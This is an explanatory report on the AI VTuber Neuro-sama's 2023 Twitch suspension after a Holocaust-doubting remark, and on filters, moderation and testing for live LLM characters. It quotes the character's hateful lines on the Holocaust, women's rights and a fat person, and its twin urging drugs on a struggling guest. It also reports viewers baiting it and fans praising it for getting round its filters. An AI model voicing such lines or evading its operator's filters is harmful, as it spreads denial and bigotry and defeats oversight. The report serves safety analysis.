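# Neuro-sama's January 2023 Twitch Ban and Its Holocaust Remark

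## What Neuro-sama said and why Twitch suspended the channel

Neuro-sama is an animated character that plays video games and talks with viewers on the live-streaming site Twitch. It was built by a British programmer known as Vedal. Its speech comes from a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that writes replies by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. On 11 January 2023, a little over three weeks after the character first spoke on air, Twitch suspended the channel for two weeks for "hateful conduct", the category of its rules that covers hate speech. Twitch did not publicly explain the suspension, but most observers attributed it to a remark on 28 December 2022 in which Neuro-sama expressed doubt about the Holocaust.

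### Origin and first weeks

The earliest version of Neuro-sama could not talk. It learned to play osu!, a free rhythm game in which the player clicks shapes in time to music. Vedal streamed some of those sessions, according to Kotaku's *AI-Controlled VTuber Streams Games On Twitch, Denies Holocaust* (2023), but the program had no avatar or personality. Vice's *This Virtual Twitch Streamer is Controlled Entirely By AI*, which draws on an interview with Vedal, dates the program to 2018, while some other outlets give 2019.

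The talking character first appeared on 19 December 2022, in a stream lasting nine and a half hours. Vedal combined a free sample avatar from the company Live2D with an anime-style voice and an LLM. According to the fan-edited Virtual YouTuber Wiki, one program plays the game from a small greyscale image of it, while a separate program writes replies to viewers, which a voice model reads aloud. Vedal would not tell Kotaku much about the LLM except that it had learned from a large amount of internet text.

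VTubers are streamers who appear as animated avatars, and many were on Twitch before Neuro-sama. Normally a hidden person does the talking while motion-tracking software copies that person's movements onto the avatar, as Sportskeeda explained in an early article on the channel. With Neuro-sama, software does both. A human VTuber can skip a nasty question or keep her answer to herself, but here any such restraint had to come from the model or from the filters and moderators around it.

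The format also encouraged nasty questions. Neuro-sama answers messages that viewers type in Twitch's public chat during a broadcast, and Vedal told Vice that these exchanges were what made the character entertaining to watch.

The audience grew fast. Between the first day and 31 December, the peak number of simultaneous viewers rose from 516 to 3,393 and the channel's following grew from 2,825 to about 40,000, according to the Virtual YouTuber Wiki. The channel passed 50,000 followers on 3 January. On 6 January, Tubefilter's *There’s an AI VTuber now and it has 70,000 followers on Twitch* (2023) reported more than 70,000, and Dexerto's *AI VTuber Neuro-sama banned from Twitch* reported close to 100,000 by the time of the ban.

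Dexerto reports that the channel gained nearly 40,000 of those followers in the last 30 days, while Mein-MMO's *Viewers extract terrible statements from AI streamer on Twitch* says over 92,000. The higher number must be more accurate, since the channel had fewer than 3,000 followers when the character launched. Their averages for viewers per stream also differ (3,489 and 2,383), probably because they used different tracking sites.

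### From the remark to the ban

Neuro-sama made the Holocaust remark during the 28 December stream, the same day it beat mrekk, the top-ranked osu! player, ten games to five. A clip of the remark on Twitter drew more than half a million views.

Press coverage grew over the following two weeks. We Got This Covered's *Twitch’s Latest Star Neuro-Sama Is Completely AI Driven*, from the first days of January, mentioned the clip and warned that viewers often baited the character into inflammatory answers. Vice's profile, published on 5 January, quoted a line about torture ("Probably electrocution, but fire is also fun") but left out the Holocaust remark. Kotaku mentioned the Holocaust in its headline on 6 January. By then, Vedal could say he had already strengthened his filters. The technology site Futurism covered the story on 10 January, also mentioning the Holocaust in its headline.

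Twitch banned the channel the next day. An automated Twitter account that tracks Twitch suspensions announced the ban, and the channel page showed a stock notice about a violation of "Twitch's Community Guidelines or Terms of Service", as Sportskeeda reported. In a message on the chat platform Discord, printed by Kotaku (2023), Vedal told his followers that the ban would last two weeks and that he was "not sure why something about hateful conduct". He said he would "try to appeal and find out more" and was glad to have time to work on upgrades in the meantime.

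Neuro-sama returned on 25 January, exactly fourteen days after the ban began. If Vedal did appeal, it did not shorten the suspension.

### What the character said

Journalists reported at least three versions of the Holocaust remark, which differ on who brought the subject up and how strong the denial was.

Kotaku reports that a viewer asked about the Holocaust and Neuro-sama answered, "I'm not sure if I believe it." Morrissy's *AI VTuber Neuro-sama Banned From Twitch After Holocaust Denial Comment* gives the same quote and order of events, and adds the date. Pabriga's *Controversial AI streamer Neuro Sama finally banned on Twitch*, written for Dot Esports, mentions no viewer. In that account, Neuro-sama asks, "Have any of you heard of the Holocaust?" and then says it isn't sure it believes it, so it seems to have raised the topic unprompted. Stealth Optional reports that Neuro-sama asked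 the same question in response to comments in chat, but then said, "I don't think it happened."

The first two versions are compatible. Sportskeeda reports the question and the expression of doubt as a single answer to someone in the audience. Mein-MMO, whose article links to the clip, likewise reports that a viewer asked whether the Holocaust had really happened, and that Neuro-sama replied by asking whether anyone had heard of it and saying it was not sure it believed it. Kotaku seems to have quoted only the second half of the reply, and Dot Esports seems to have left out the viewer's message.

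The viewer's exact words are less certain. Morrissy reports that the viewer asked what the character thought about the Holocaust, a more neutral question than the one in Mein-MMO's account.

No other source matches Stealth Optional's wording, and there is little reason to trust it. The article once calls the character "Neuro-Dana" and says the ban came "shortly afterwards", although it came two weeks later. The best-supported account is therefore that a viewer asked and the character answered with doubt. The viewer's role matters to anyone who runs a similar character, because a check on incoming messages might catch a remark that a viewer provokes but not one that the model produces unprompted.

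Neuro-sama also said, when asked about women's rights, that they did not exist, and called this its "own personal opinion", according to Al-Sibai's Futurism article, *Cutesy AI Live Streamer Goes Off the Rails, Denies Holocaust*. When someone asked it about the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle of whether to sacrifice one person to save several from a runaway trolley, it said the solution was "definitely" to throw a fat person onto the tracks, because "he deserves it".

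*Incident 448* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists these two remarks and the one about the Holocaust under 28 December. But the only report it cites is Kotaku's article, which does not date these two, so they may well come from different streams.

Sportskeeda mentions a Reddit thread about possible homophobia, in which commenters also claimed that Neuro-sama had said it liked Nazis. That claim is hearsay, and none of the main reports repeats it. Kotaku noted that Neuro-sama often went for long stretches without saying anything hateful. Vedal said the character tries to make a witty comment on whatever viewers type, which would account for an edgy reply to an edgy question.

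### Twitch's rule on Holocaust denial

Holocaust denial was very likely grounds for suspension under Twitch's rules at the time. Morrissy, writing that same week, quotes the hateful conduct policy as prohibiting "denial of the existence of a genocide, including the Holocaust". The December 2025 version of Twitch's *Community Guidelines* contains the same phrase as an example under a wider ban on mocking or denying well-documented hate crimes and genocides. A second example is calling such a mass murder a hoax.

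"I'm not sure if I believe it" literally expresses doubt, not denial. A streamer who made that argument on appeal would probably fail, because professing doubt is a familiar way of denying the Holocaust without quite saying so, as Sportskeeda also pointed out about this remark.

Twitch's policy can also apply even if a language model has no hateful intentions. The version in force in January 2023 had applied for two years. When Twitch announced it in *Introducing Our New Hateful Conduct & Harassment Policy* (2020), the company said its safety team would judge the content of a statement and not rely solely on perceived intent. The current guidelines prohibit the conduct they list "regardless of your intent". They allow satire only where the context is clear and the joke exposes or criticises the abuse, and a flippant answer to a stranger's question about the Holocaust does neither.

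After the ban, some people on Twitter asked whether the AI or the viewers who provoked it were to blame. Twitch's current guidelines hold streamers responsible for whatever appears on their stream, with an allowance for those who try in good faith to remove abuse from third parties. That allowance would cover a hateful message in Twitch chat, but probably not Neuro-sama's reply, since it came from the channel's own character.

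Twitch said in 2020 that temporary suspensions last from 24 hours to 30 days, depending on the severity of the violation, whether the user has repeated it and the user's record. The most severe violations bring an indefinite suspension on the first offence. Neuro-sama's two-week suspension was near the middle of the temporary range, which suggests that Twitch took the matter seriously but doesn't show what the offence was.

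### Did the Holocaust remark cause the ban?

There is good circumstantial evidence that the Holocaust remark led to the suspension. Twitch told Vedal the ban was for hateful conduct, and its hateful conduct policy explicitly lists Holocaust denial. The remark was also by far the best known of Neuro-sama's offensive lines. A clip of it had gone viral and the remark had made headlines, so anyone who wanted to report the channel could easily find evidence.

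The main difficulty with the usual explanation is that the ban came two weeks after the remark, a long time for a site whose guidelines promise a "swift response" from reviewers who work around the clock. But Twitch's *Hateful Conduct Education Resource*, a training page for users, says that the company acts on every valid *reported* instance, and nobody outside Twitch knows when the reports came in. Many people will have heard of the remark only from Kotaku's article, five days before the ban, or from Futurism's, one day before. Many late reports would explain the gap quite well. Although this is a guess, it makes the delay weak evidence against the usual explanation.

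Twitch may have suspended the channel over one of the other remarks. Its hateful conduct policy lists sex as a protected characteristic, so a moderator could plausibly have acted on the line about women's rights. The trolley answer is a less likely cause because the policy does not list body weight. Twitch might also have counted several remarks together, since repetition makes a suspension longer. Neuro-sama was on air for hours a day, so the cause could also have been something from the second week of January that never became a famous clip. One fan quoted in SVG's *The Upsetting Reasons Why This AI VTuber Was Banned From Twitch* insisted that the character had been "clean" since Vedal's changes, which would suggest a cause in December, but this is only one person's impression.

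The people closest to the channel did not know the specific reason either. Vedal's message gives only the category, hateful conduct. Sportskeeda reported that a Reddit user who claimed to moderate the channel also cited hateful conduct without giving specifics. Twitch did not answer Kotaku's request for comment, and it does not make individual enforcement decisions public.

Fans came up with their own explanations. SVG reported two: that the message board 4chan was behind the incident, and that Twitch feared AI streamers might outdo human ones. The 4chan theory would at most explain who asked the question. There is no evidence for the other theory, and Twitch let the channel back after two weeks.

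The Holocaust remark was probably the cause of the ban, or at least one of the causes, but the more careful reports did not say so. Kotaku wrote that it was "not immediately clear" what the offending incident was, and Dexerto wrote that the exact reason was unknown. Stealth Optional presented a likely inference as fact when it wrote, in effect, that Twitch banned an AI for denying the Holocaust.

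## How to keep a live AI character within the rules, and what Vedal changed

Software selects a message from Twitch chat, the LLM writes a reply, a voice model converts the reply to speech, and the speech goes out on the stream. An operator can add a check at any of these steps, or change what the model learns beforehand. Vedal said he was using several such safeguards before Twitch banned the channel.

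### From a chat message to a spoken reply

Thousands of viewers type more messages than one character can answer, so the software has to select which ones to answer. Vedal told Kotaku that Neuro-sama "picks what to respond to within a limited window". He probably meant that it considers only the most recent messages, though "window" can also mean the amount of text an LLM can process at once.

In most systems of this kind, the software then combines the chosen message, a description of the character and the last few exchanges into one text. The LLM continues that text, and the continuation is the reply. The reply therefore depends on the character's description and the recent conversation as well as the viewer's message.

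Nobody outside the project knows how closely Neuro-sama follows this pattern. Vedal has not named the LLM, which he says was trained on internet text, or explained where in the system his filters run. Tubefilter reported that he withheld the details because he feared copycats.

Captions appear on screen along with the speech, as a screenshot in Ye (2025) shows, so an operator who blocks a line has to stop the caption as well as the voice.

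The character's lines also come from sources other than chat, so only a check on the finished reply covers them all. According to the Virtual YouTuber Wiki, Neuro-sama makes unprompted remarks, and the program that writes its lines also responds to games such as Minecraft. In February 2023 Vedal added videos and the speech of human guests as inputs.

### Checking viewers' messages

An input filter removes unacceptable viewer messages before the model receives them. It is fast, takes little compute, and is useful for a character that tends to repeat a question before answering it. Vice quoted one reply that begins, "I'm griefing chat? No, I'm merely describing chat." If a viewer's message contained a slur, the character could repeat it in the same way.

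Twitch provides a filter of this kind, called AutoMod, which uses machine learning to hold back suspect chat messages for a moderator to review. Streamers can set its strictness separately for several kinds of content and add their own banned words. Vedal has not said whether he uses it.

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod on private streams. They sent it more than 107,000 comments from four research collections of hateful and harmless text. At its strictest setting, it flagged only 22% of the hateful messages, and 12.3% of those about race, ethnicity or religion. On two collections of implicit hate, which mostly avoids slurs, it flagged 6.8%. When the researchers added slurs to messages that AutoMod had missed, it removed every message, so it was evidently relying on the slurs.

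AutoMod also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless examples that used sensitive words to teach or to support a group.

These figures come from tests two years after the ban and don't measure Vedal's own filters. Even a perfect hate-speech filter for chat might not have stopped the exchange about the Holocaust, because by most accounts a viewer simply asked about it, and a question like that breaks no rule. To protect the character, an input filter has to remove messages that are likely to draw a bad answer, a much larger and vaguer group than hateful messages.

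A strict filter of that kind also costs the show some of its best material, because odd questions produce many of the funny exchanges.

### Changing what the model learns

Vedal blamed the offensive lines on the character's attempts to be witty, and said that getting AI to follow human values was an open research problem.

The explanation is plausible, since an LLM trained on internet text has learned from many jokes about atrocities. But the internet also contains plenty of sincere Holocaust denial, and the model could have picked up the phrase there instead. Vedal did not say whether the wit came from instructions or from training examples, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

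Curating training data, which means choosing by hand what a model learns from, deals with either cause. Vedal told Kotaku that Neuro-sama's data was "manually curated to mitigate negative biases". He can hardly have meant all of it, because nobody can read all the text that goes into an LLM, and few independent programmers train one from scratch. More likely he curated a smaller set of examples and used them to train an existing model further, a common method called fine-tuning. That would make some replies less likely but would not remove what the model had already learned.

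Curation can also damage the character. *Beyond a Conventional Chatbot* (Hu and Freeman, 2026) analysed 1,891 comments on a fan channel's videos of Neuro-sama. Some viewers blamed its bad behaviour on training data from sites such as Reddit, but one warned that big changes could destroy the personality of Neuro-sama and its "twin", Evil Neuro, "like a lobotomy". The paper concludes that creators of AI streamers usually prefer small patches, such as mute controls, for this reason. That conclusion is based on viewers' opinions, not on anything Vedal said to the researchers, though a creator whose income depends on a popular character would have good reason to be cautious.

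Curation may also never end. Jessa Lingel, a communication scholar who has studied the channel, says in Annenberg School for Communication's *What Makes an AI Livestreamer Seem Real?* that Neuro-sama's exchanges with Twitch chat "become part of her learning dataset". If that is literally true, someone has to keep curating the new conversations. Al-Sibai compared Neuro-sama with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became notorious for Nazi remarks after trolls manipulated it.

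### Checking the reply before it is spoken

An output filter checks the model's reply before the voice model turns it into speech. The simplest kind looks for words on a list. Others use a second AI model to classify the reply. Vedal told Vice that some of his filters were "powered by AI", but did not say whether these checked chat or speech.

The Holocaust remark shows why word lists are not enough. "I'm not sure if I believe it" contains no offensive word and would be harmless as an answer to a question about ghosts. A filter can recognise it as Holocaust denial only if it also checks the viewer's question or the character's previous sentence. This matters most in systems that start speaking before the reply is complete, because a filter that checks one sentence at a time could block the sentence that names the Holocaust and let the doubt through. Checking the whole reply first is safer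 but makes the character slower to answer.

Vedal seems to have chosen a topic block, which stops every mention of a subject. He told Kotaku that "she will not talk about the Holocaust as the filters have been improved". If the block works as he described, it also stops Neuro-sama from affirming that the Holocaust happened. Twitch's rule is much narrower, since it prohibits denial but allows streamers to talk about the Holocaust accurately.

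A filter that checks the meaning of each reply would match the rule better than one that blocks the whole topic. It would allow "Yes, it happened" and stop "I'm not sure if I believe it". However, it has to classify sarcasm and half-finished jokes within a second or two, and its mistakes are hard to predict. For a comedy channel, blocking the topic of the Holocaust seems the better choice. Few viewers watch Neuro-sama to learn history, and wrongly allowing one denial does far more harm than wrongly blocking a correct answer.

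The same method would not have worked for the remark about women's rights. Blocking every mention of women would make normal conversation impossible, and if only the phrase "women's rights" were blocked, the model could still produce sexist answers in many other ways. A topic block suits a narrow subject that the show can do without. For everything else, the operator needs a human moderator or a filter that accounts for meaning.

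A good filter can also fail because the operator set it up incorrectly. Twitch temporarily suspended *Nothing, Forever*, an endless AI-generated parody of *Seinfeld*, in February 2023 after it aired offensive remarks about gay people. The Decoder reported that the show's makers had switched from one of OpenAI's language models to a less safe one, and had wrongly assumed they were using OpenAI's moderation system correctly. Skyler Hartle, one of the creators, said, "We thought we had solved for this problem".

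The show returned on 8 March with added content moderation and an "audit view", according to The Decoder's *24/7 AI Seinfeld show is back on Twitch* (2023). Its makers reported no further flags, but the show had been back for only three days. Anyone running a similar show should send lines the filter should block through the complete live system, and repeat this test after every model change. The system should also keep the character silent if the filter does not respond.

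Neuro-sama's filters later became a visible part of the show. Lingel and Wanyan Wu analysed 15 months of streams for a 2025 paper and found that when a filter blocks a line, the character says "filtered" instead. They also reported that Vedal can switch off any of the filters.

Most AI products hide blocked text, but on a live show there is a practical case for announcing that something was blocked. The spoken word fills an otherwise unexplained silence and lets monitors hear that the filter has acted. But viewers also learn that they have found a sensitive subject, and they can imagine a worse line than the one the model wrote. The off switch is useful for testing, but someone could forget to turn the filter back on.

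Different platforms may also need different filters. Neuro-sama has streamed on the Chinese site Bilibili since August 2024, and the channel there has an additional filter, according to the Virtual YouTuber Wiki.

### Delays and human monitors

The operator can give the filter or a person time to act by holding each reply briefly before the voice model reads it, or by delaying the whole broadcast. A second or two is enough for most software checks, but a person needs longer to read a line, understand it in context and press a button, and by then the chat may have moved on. Vedal has not mentioned using a deliberate delay, and in March 2024 he announced that he had made the character respond faster.

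Without a delay, human monitors can mostly just limit the damage after a bad line airs. Vedal told Kotaku that he had "a team of people moderating twitch chat who check everything she says". He did not say whether they checked lines before or after the audience heard them. Chat moderators normally watch the same broadcast as everyone else, so they probably heard a bad line when the viewers did. They could then mute the character or end the stream, but they could not stop viewers from clipping it.

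In an interview that Kotaku published on 4 February, after the ban, Vedal said that apart from singing, his only control over Neuro-sama's speech on stream was "the ability to cancel anything that could potentially compromise Twitch's ToS", meaning its terms of service. This could refer to a button, an automatic filter or both. He had said a month earlier that he curated the training data, so he did have some influence over what Neuro-sama said. He probably meant that he does not write the lines and can only stop them.

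Hu and Freeman argue that constant manual control overloads the creator and leaves less room for the banter that viewers enjoy. They quote a viewer who noticed that Vedal "sometimes gets way too busy managing Neuro". A separate moderator would solve part of that problem.

All these safeguards have a bigger downside on a channel where people watch for the unexpected. *Even More Kawaii than Real-Person-Driven VTubers?* (Wei, He and Tyson, 2025), a study of 108,000 Reddit posts and comments and 136,000 YouTube comments about Neuro-sama, found that viewers consistently treated Neuro-sama's randomness as an endearing personality trait rather than a technical fault. Ye describes the design problem as keeping the persona stable "without losing unpredictability". An operator can't solve it by making every reply bland, because the audience would leave.

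### What Vedal changed, and when

Vedal announced his best-known safety changes before the ban. On 5 January 2023, Vice quoted him as saying that many filters were in place and that "there currently needs to be a human there to moderate". He also said he usually made improvements before each day's stream.

Kotaku's interview, published the next day, has the fullest list of measures: stronger filters, curated data, a team checking what Neuro-sama said, and no more talk of the Holocaust. Al-Sibai repeated these points on 10 January, the day before the ban.

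Vedal may have started work on the filters before the Holocaust remark. He said he had worked on them "since the first few streams", and by 28 December the character had been streaming daily for more than a week. But Kotaku's *AI VTuber Banned for Hateful Conduct Now Undistinguishable From Real Twitch Stars* (2023) says he began improving the chat filters and the character's responses immediately after the remark. Both could be true if he already had general filters and then added the block on the Holocaust. He had added that block by 6 January.

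Much less is known about what Vedal changed during the two-week ban. In a message to followers, he promised "improvements and upgrades" but named none and did not mention safety. The only specific work on record is speech recognition, which the Virtual YouTuber Wiki says he tested in Discord calls during the suspension. That feature let Neuro-sama talk with human guests but did not restrict what the AI said.

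The changes Vedal described to Kotaku were not a response to the suspension, although later accounts can make the ban look like the start of the safety work. Mein-MMO's *What happened to the AI that attracted thousands of viewers* says he announced that the character would return in a "changed and adapted form" to prevent further problems. He may well have tightened the filters again during the two-week ban, given how often he updated the system.

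Vedal added one precaution after Neuro-sama returned. She began reacting to videos in February, and he chose the first ones himself from fans' suggestions on Discord. He told Kotaku that he planned to let Twitch chat suggest videos too, but only after a moderator had checked them. This is an input check that a person has time to do, because a video does not have to play immediately.

### Why a good filter still lets something through

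A live character says so many lines that even a rare failure becomes likely over time. Suppose a character says one line every 10 seconds, 1 in 10,000 of the lines its model writes breaks a rule, and an output filter catches 95% of the rule-breaking lines. These numbers are assumptions, not measurements of Neuro-sama.

A nine-hour stream then contains 3,240 lines, and 100 such streams contain 324,000. Over those 100 streams, the model would write about 32 rule-breaking lines, and the filter would miss an average of 1.6 of them. The chance that any single line breaks a rule and gets through is 0.0001 × 0.05, or 1 in 200,000. The chance of at least one breach in *n* lines is 1 − (1 − 0.000005)ⁿ, which is about 80% for the 100 streams.

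Streams of two and a half hours would reduce the chance to about 36%. Neuro-sama's debut lasted more than nine hours, and Vice listed a daily five-hour slot in early January. Vedal later said he had cut streams to two or three hours, partly to keep them from becoming boring. The table shows the chance of at least one breach over 100 streams of each length, for filters of different quality.

| Assumed share of rule-breaking lines caught | 9 hours | 5 hours | 2.5 hours |
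|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 28% | 16% | 9% |
| 95% | 80% | 59% | 36% |
| 80% | over 99% | 97% | 83% |

Shorter streams lower the chance of a breach only because the character says less. Over 360 short streams, it would talk for as long as over 100 long ones, and the chance of a breach would again be 80%.

People are poor at catching what the filter misses because bad lines are so rare. Under the same assumptions, a monitor would have to watch about 60 nine-hour streams, on average, to hear one. If the filter wrongly blocked 1 harmless line in 100, it would interrupt each stream about 32 times, which might tempt an operator to loosen it after the first evening.

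The calculation assumes a constant rate of bad lines, which is too optimistic for a public chat. Mein-MMO reported in January 2023 that viewers were enticing Neuro-sama into controversial statements, and a viral clip encourages more people to try. If they raised the model's rate of bad lines to 1 in 1,000 for one hour of each nine-hour stream, the chance of a breach over 100 streams would rise from 80% to 96% with the same filter.

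The filter's catch rate would probably fall as well. An operator may measure 95% on ordinary bad lines, but viewers who look for gaps focus on the subjects where the filter is weakest and share what they find. Vedal's improvements before each stream help counter this because he can close the gaps he knows about, but he usually learns about them after the audience does.

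## How to judge whether the safeguards worked

Neuro-sama returned to Twitch on 25 January 2023 and opened the stream with "Your Reality", a song from the game *Doki Doki Literature Club!* Automaton's *AI VTuber Neuro-sama is back from its Twitch ban* (2023), by Sayoko Narita, reports that the character was less foul-mouthed than before and thanked viewers profusely. It was still eccentric. It said it might elope with a new boyfriend and guessed that it had been banned because Twitch's staff frown on streaming.

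Vedal said the character now had "improved memory, chat AI and filters", and he evidently worked on the filters around the time of the ban. Narita thought the updates might explain the milder tone. The filters alone probably don't explain it, because removing swear words wouldn't make the character sound grateful. The new chat AI is a likelier cause. The audience may have helped too, since fans who had waited two weeks for a stream had little reason to bait the character on its first night back.

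The channel had close to 100,000 followers at the time of the ban and 845,000 by September 2025, according to Wei and colleagues, and has since passed a million. Hu and Freeman report that in November 2025 Neuro-sama was the only non-human streamer among the 20 most-subscribed in Twitch's history.

Published accounts of those years mention no second suspension. A suspension of such a large channel would have been hard to miss, since an automated Twitter account announces Twitch suspensions.

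### Why a clean record is weak evidence

Before Twitch suspends a channel, the character has to break a rule, someone usually has to report it, and a reviewer has to decide that the remark deserves a suspension. A filter affects only the first step. Viewers who enjoy the character's bad behaviour are unlikely to report it, and a remark that nobody clips may never reach a reviewer. The ban came two weeks after the Holocaust remark, even though a clip was circulating on Twitter.

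A channel can go hundreds of streams without a suspension and still break Twitch's rules often. Suppose a channel has run 500 streams without a suspension. With 95% confidence, the chance of a suspension on any one stream is below about 0.6%, because at that rate a channel would have only a 5% chance of getting through 500 streams without one (0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If Twitch suspends the channel for only 1 in 20 of the streams that contain a breach, breaches could occur in as many as about 12% of streams. The 500 streams and the 1-in-20 rate are both assumptions, and nobody outside Twitch knows how often a breach leads to a suspension.

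Popularity is even weaker evidence, because it mainly shows that people like the show. The channel gained most of its first 100,000 followers during the weeks when the character was making its most notorious remarks, and Automaton counted those remarks among the reasons for the channel's success. A large audience does make a clean record slightly more informative, because more people could notice a bad line.

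An operator could produce much better evidence by logging every line the model writes, having people check a random sample of those the filter allowed, and publishing the results. Vedal has not published anything like this. Outsiders could count how often Neuro-sama says "filtered" in recorded streams, but that count would leave out anything the filter missed.

### The failure at *Nothing, Forever*

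The *Seinfeld* parody *Nothing, Forever* ran around the clock for more than seven weeks before Twitch suspended it. On 5 February 2023, its lead character, Larry Feinberg, said in a stand-up routine that he was thinking of doing a bit about how being transgender is a mental illness. The suspension lasted 14 days, the same as Neuro-sama's.

The makers gave two explanations. They first said, in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that OpenAI's Davinci model had an outage and that they had switched to Curie, an older, simpler model, to keep the show running. They said OpenAI's moderation tools had worked with Davinci but "were not successful with Curie".

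They soon corrected this in a second statement, printed in Shacknews' *AI Seinfeld banned on Twitch over transphobic jokes*, and admitted that they had not been using the tools correctly. Gizmodo's *Twitch Kicks AI-Generated Seinfeld Show Off Air After Not-Jerry Makes Transphobic Remark* reports that they had never installed the moderation system. The Guardian's *AI-generated Seinfeld parody banned on Twitch over transphobic standup bit* (2023) reports that co-creator Skyler Hartle promised to install it before the show returned and to look into a second system as a backup.

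If the correction is right, the show avoided a ban for seven weeks without a working filter. The main reason was probably how Davinci behaved, but the makers had taken those weeks as a sign that their moderation worked.

Neuro-sama likely had some filters running on 28 December, but they did not detect that the remark was Holocaust denial, so Vedal could fix the problem by blocking the topic. A longer list of banned subjects would not have helped *Nothing, Forever*, because its moderation system was not checking the script.

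Checking viewers' messages would not have helped, because Larry's line came from a regular stand-up slot, not a viewer's question. The makers could have shown a holding screen until Davinci came back, which would have lost them an evening's broadcast instead of two weeks.

### What viewers noticed

Hu and Freeman's study is the closest thing to a public record of how Neuro-sama behaved after the ban, but it examines viewers' reactions rather than the safeguards. They collected more than 30,000 comments on 331 clips from one fan channel, covering January 2023 to April 2025. They kept comments of more than ten words, then sampled up to 20 per video, half from the more-liked comments and half from the less-liked. They sorted the resulting 1,891 comments by theme.

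Of these, about 270 comments (14.22%) concerned the difficulty of moderating the character, either by controlling it during a live stream (5.97%) or by improving its ethics in advance (8.25%). About 134 comments (7.09%) traced biased or toxic behaviour to its training data.

These percentages are shares of comments, so they don't measure how often the safeguards failed. One shocking line can draw dozens of comments, and a worse one draws none if no fan clips it. Fans also choose clips for entertainment, and many enjoy seeing the character get round its restrictions. The sample contains almost nothing from before the ban, so it can't show whether the safeguards improved.

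The individual comments are more useful. One viewer wrote that limits had to be hardcoded, "and even then somehow Neuro keeps bypassing it". Another said the filter had worked less well as the character became more complex, and that Vedal had given up on developing filters long ago. The claim that he gave up is only a fan's impression, and the additional filter on the Bilibili channel is evidence against it.

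A third viewer described Evil Neuro, Neuro-sama's "twin", repeatedly urging a guest streamer to mix chicken with drugs, even though the guest had seemed to be struggling with her mental health. That is a serious lapse, but a hate-speech filter is not designed to catch it, so anyone assessing a live character has to test for each kind of harm separately.

Hu and Freeman describe a conflict between spontaneity and control. The training data that makes the character spontaneous and lifelike may also make it toxic. Live exchanges with Vedal are fun to watch because they are spontaneous, which also makes them hard to moderate. The audience can also reward behaviour that the operator is trying to prevent. Some viewers admired Neuro-sama for garbling its words, which they took as an attempt to get unmuted.

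For *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 Neuro-sama fans, interviewed 12 and analysed live chat logs. Fans said that unpredictable, improvised exchanges between the character and its community first attracted them. They also paid to influence the show, for example by sending messages with new questions. This gives the operator a financial reason to keep taking viewers' questions, even though some may be hostile.

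Ye and colleagues recruited participants through fan groups and social media and offered official plush toys as prizes, so casual viewers may feel differently. But even these devoted fans did not want pure chaos, and the study found that a consistent persona kept them attached to the character.

Fans want the jokes to surprise them, but neither study gives any reason to think they would leave if the character reliably refused to deny the Holocaust. An operator can therefore set stricter rules than the conflict between surprise and safety suggests.

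### How current models answer

An operator today can choose from much better LLMs than those of 2022, but today's models still differ widely in how they handle antisemitism. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, tested six of them between August and October 2025. Its report, *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), covers more than 25,000 chats on 37 topics. Researchers used survey questions, open-ended prompts, longer conversations, document summaries and images, and both people and AI systems assessed the answers.

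In one test, the ADL asked the models to summarise an article that denied the Holocaust and to provide talking points in support of it. The news service JNS reports that a model scored higher if it refused and explained why. JNS gives the overall scores out of 100 as Claude 80, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21.

Those scores combine all the antisemitic and extremist content, and ADL's announcement gives no separate score for Holocaust denial. ADL does report that models tended to refute Holocaust denial better than anti-Zionist or extremist material, and that they did best on survey questions and worst on document summaries. The survey result is mildly encouraging for a streamer, because a viewer's blunt question is more like a survey question than a request to summarise an article.

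ADL designed its tests to imitate average users, "not bad actors", but many people in Twitch chat want a bad answer. Some models also wrote antisemitic lines for a YouTube persona when given fairly simple prompts. A streaming character is also a persona, so a model that behaves well as an ordinary assistant may behave worse in character.

Small operators like models that anyone can download because they can modify them freely. The ADL tested such open-source models separately, asking them for material that supports Holocaust denial. The Jewish newspaper The Forward reports that 14% "of the models" produced it. The article gives another result as a share of cases, so the 14% may also be a share of responses rather than of models.

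Instructions can affect a model's answers more than the choice of model does. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) tested several models on 500 contested historical events from 45 countries, using 11 types of prompt. At baseline, the models gave revisionist answers 10.6% to 31.6% of the time. When explicitly told to be revisionist, they gave such answers 80.7% to 96.9% of the time.

These rates cover contested history in general, not Holocaust denial specifically, and the most common fault was softening or omitting ugly facts. But short or rhetorical formats, such as social media posts and debate arguments, produced more revisionism, and a streamer's replies are usually short and often rhetorical. A character description that tells the model to be edgy could increase revisionism further.

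A better model would probably make a repeat of the December exchange less likely, but the operator still has to test it in character, with the filters on and with testers trying to provoke it. If 300 hostile prompts produce no failures, the operator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate on prompts of that kind is below about 1%.

### Who is responsible

A channel can ban viewers who persistently bait the character, but it can't rely on its audience to behave. Microsoft had the same trouble in 2016 with its chatbot Tay, which the AI Incident Database lists as a similar incident, so by 2022 a developer could expect strangers to try this. Viewers who bait the character still deserve some of the blame, because it might never have mentioned the Holocaust if nobody had asked. But the viewer who asked may not have meant to provoke anyone.

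The company that supplies the LLM is arguably also at fault, because it decides most of what the model learns and a small operator can't redo that work. ADL's scores, which range from 21 to 80, suggest that suppliers could do much more. The AI Incident Database's *Twitch users* page lists OpenAI and Stability AI as developers in the *Nothing, Forever* case and the production company Mismatch Media as deployer.

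OpenAI offered a moderation system that Mismatch Media failed to use correctly. A supplier can't foresee every character its customers will create, or check whether they have connected every safeguard. The public can't hold Neuro-sama's LLM supplier to account without knowing which LLM Vedal used.

Twitch hosts the channel and earns money from it, but it left Vedal unsure what the ban was for. Hu and Freeman add that it is largely unclear how to make AI streamers follow a platform's rules. It is hard to blame Twitch for the remark, because it can't check live speech before it airs, its rule against genocide denial was public, and it did eventually act. But unless it told Vedal more when he appealed, Twitch should have identified the offending line, which would have taken very little effort.

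Vedal bears most of the responsibility. He chose the LLM, the personality and the filters, and he decided to put the character in front of thousands of people. He was also best placed to stop the remark from airing.

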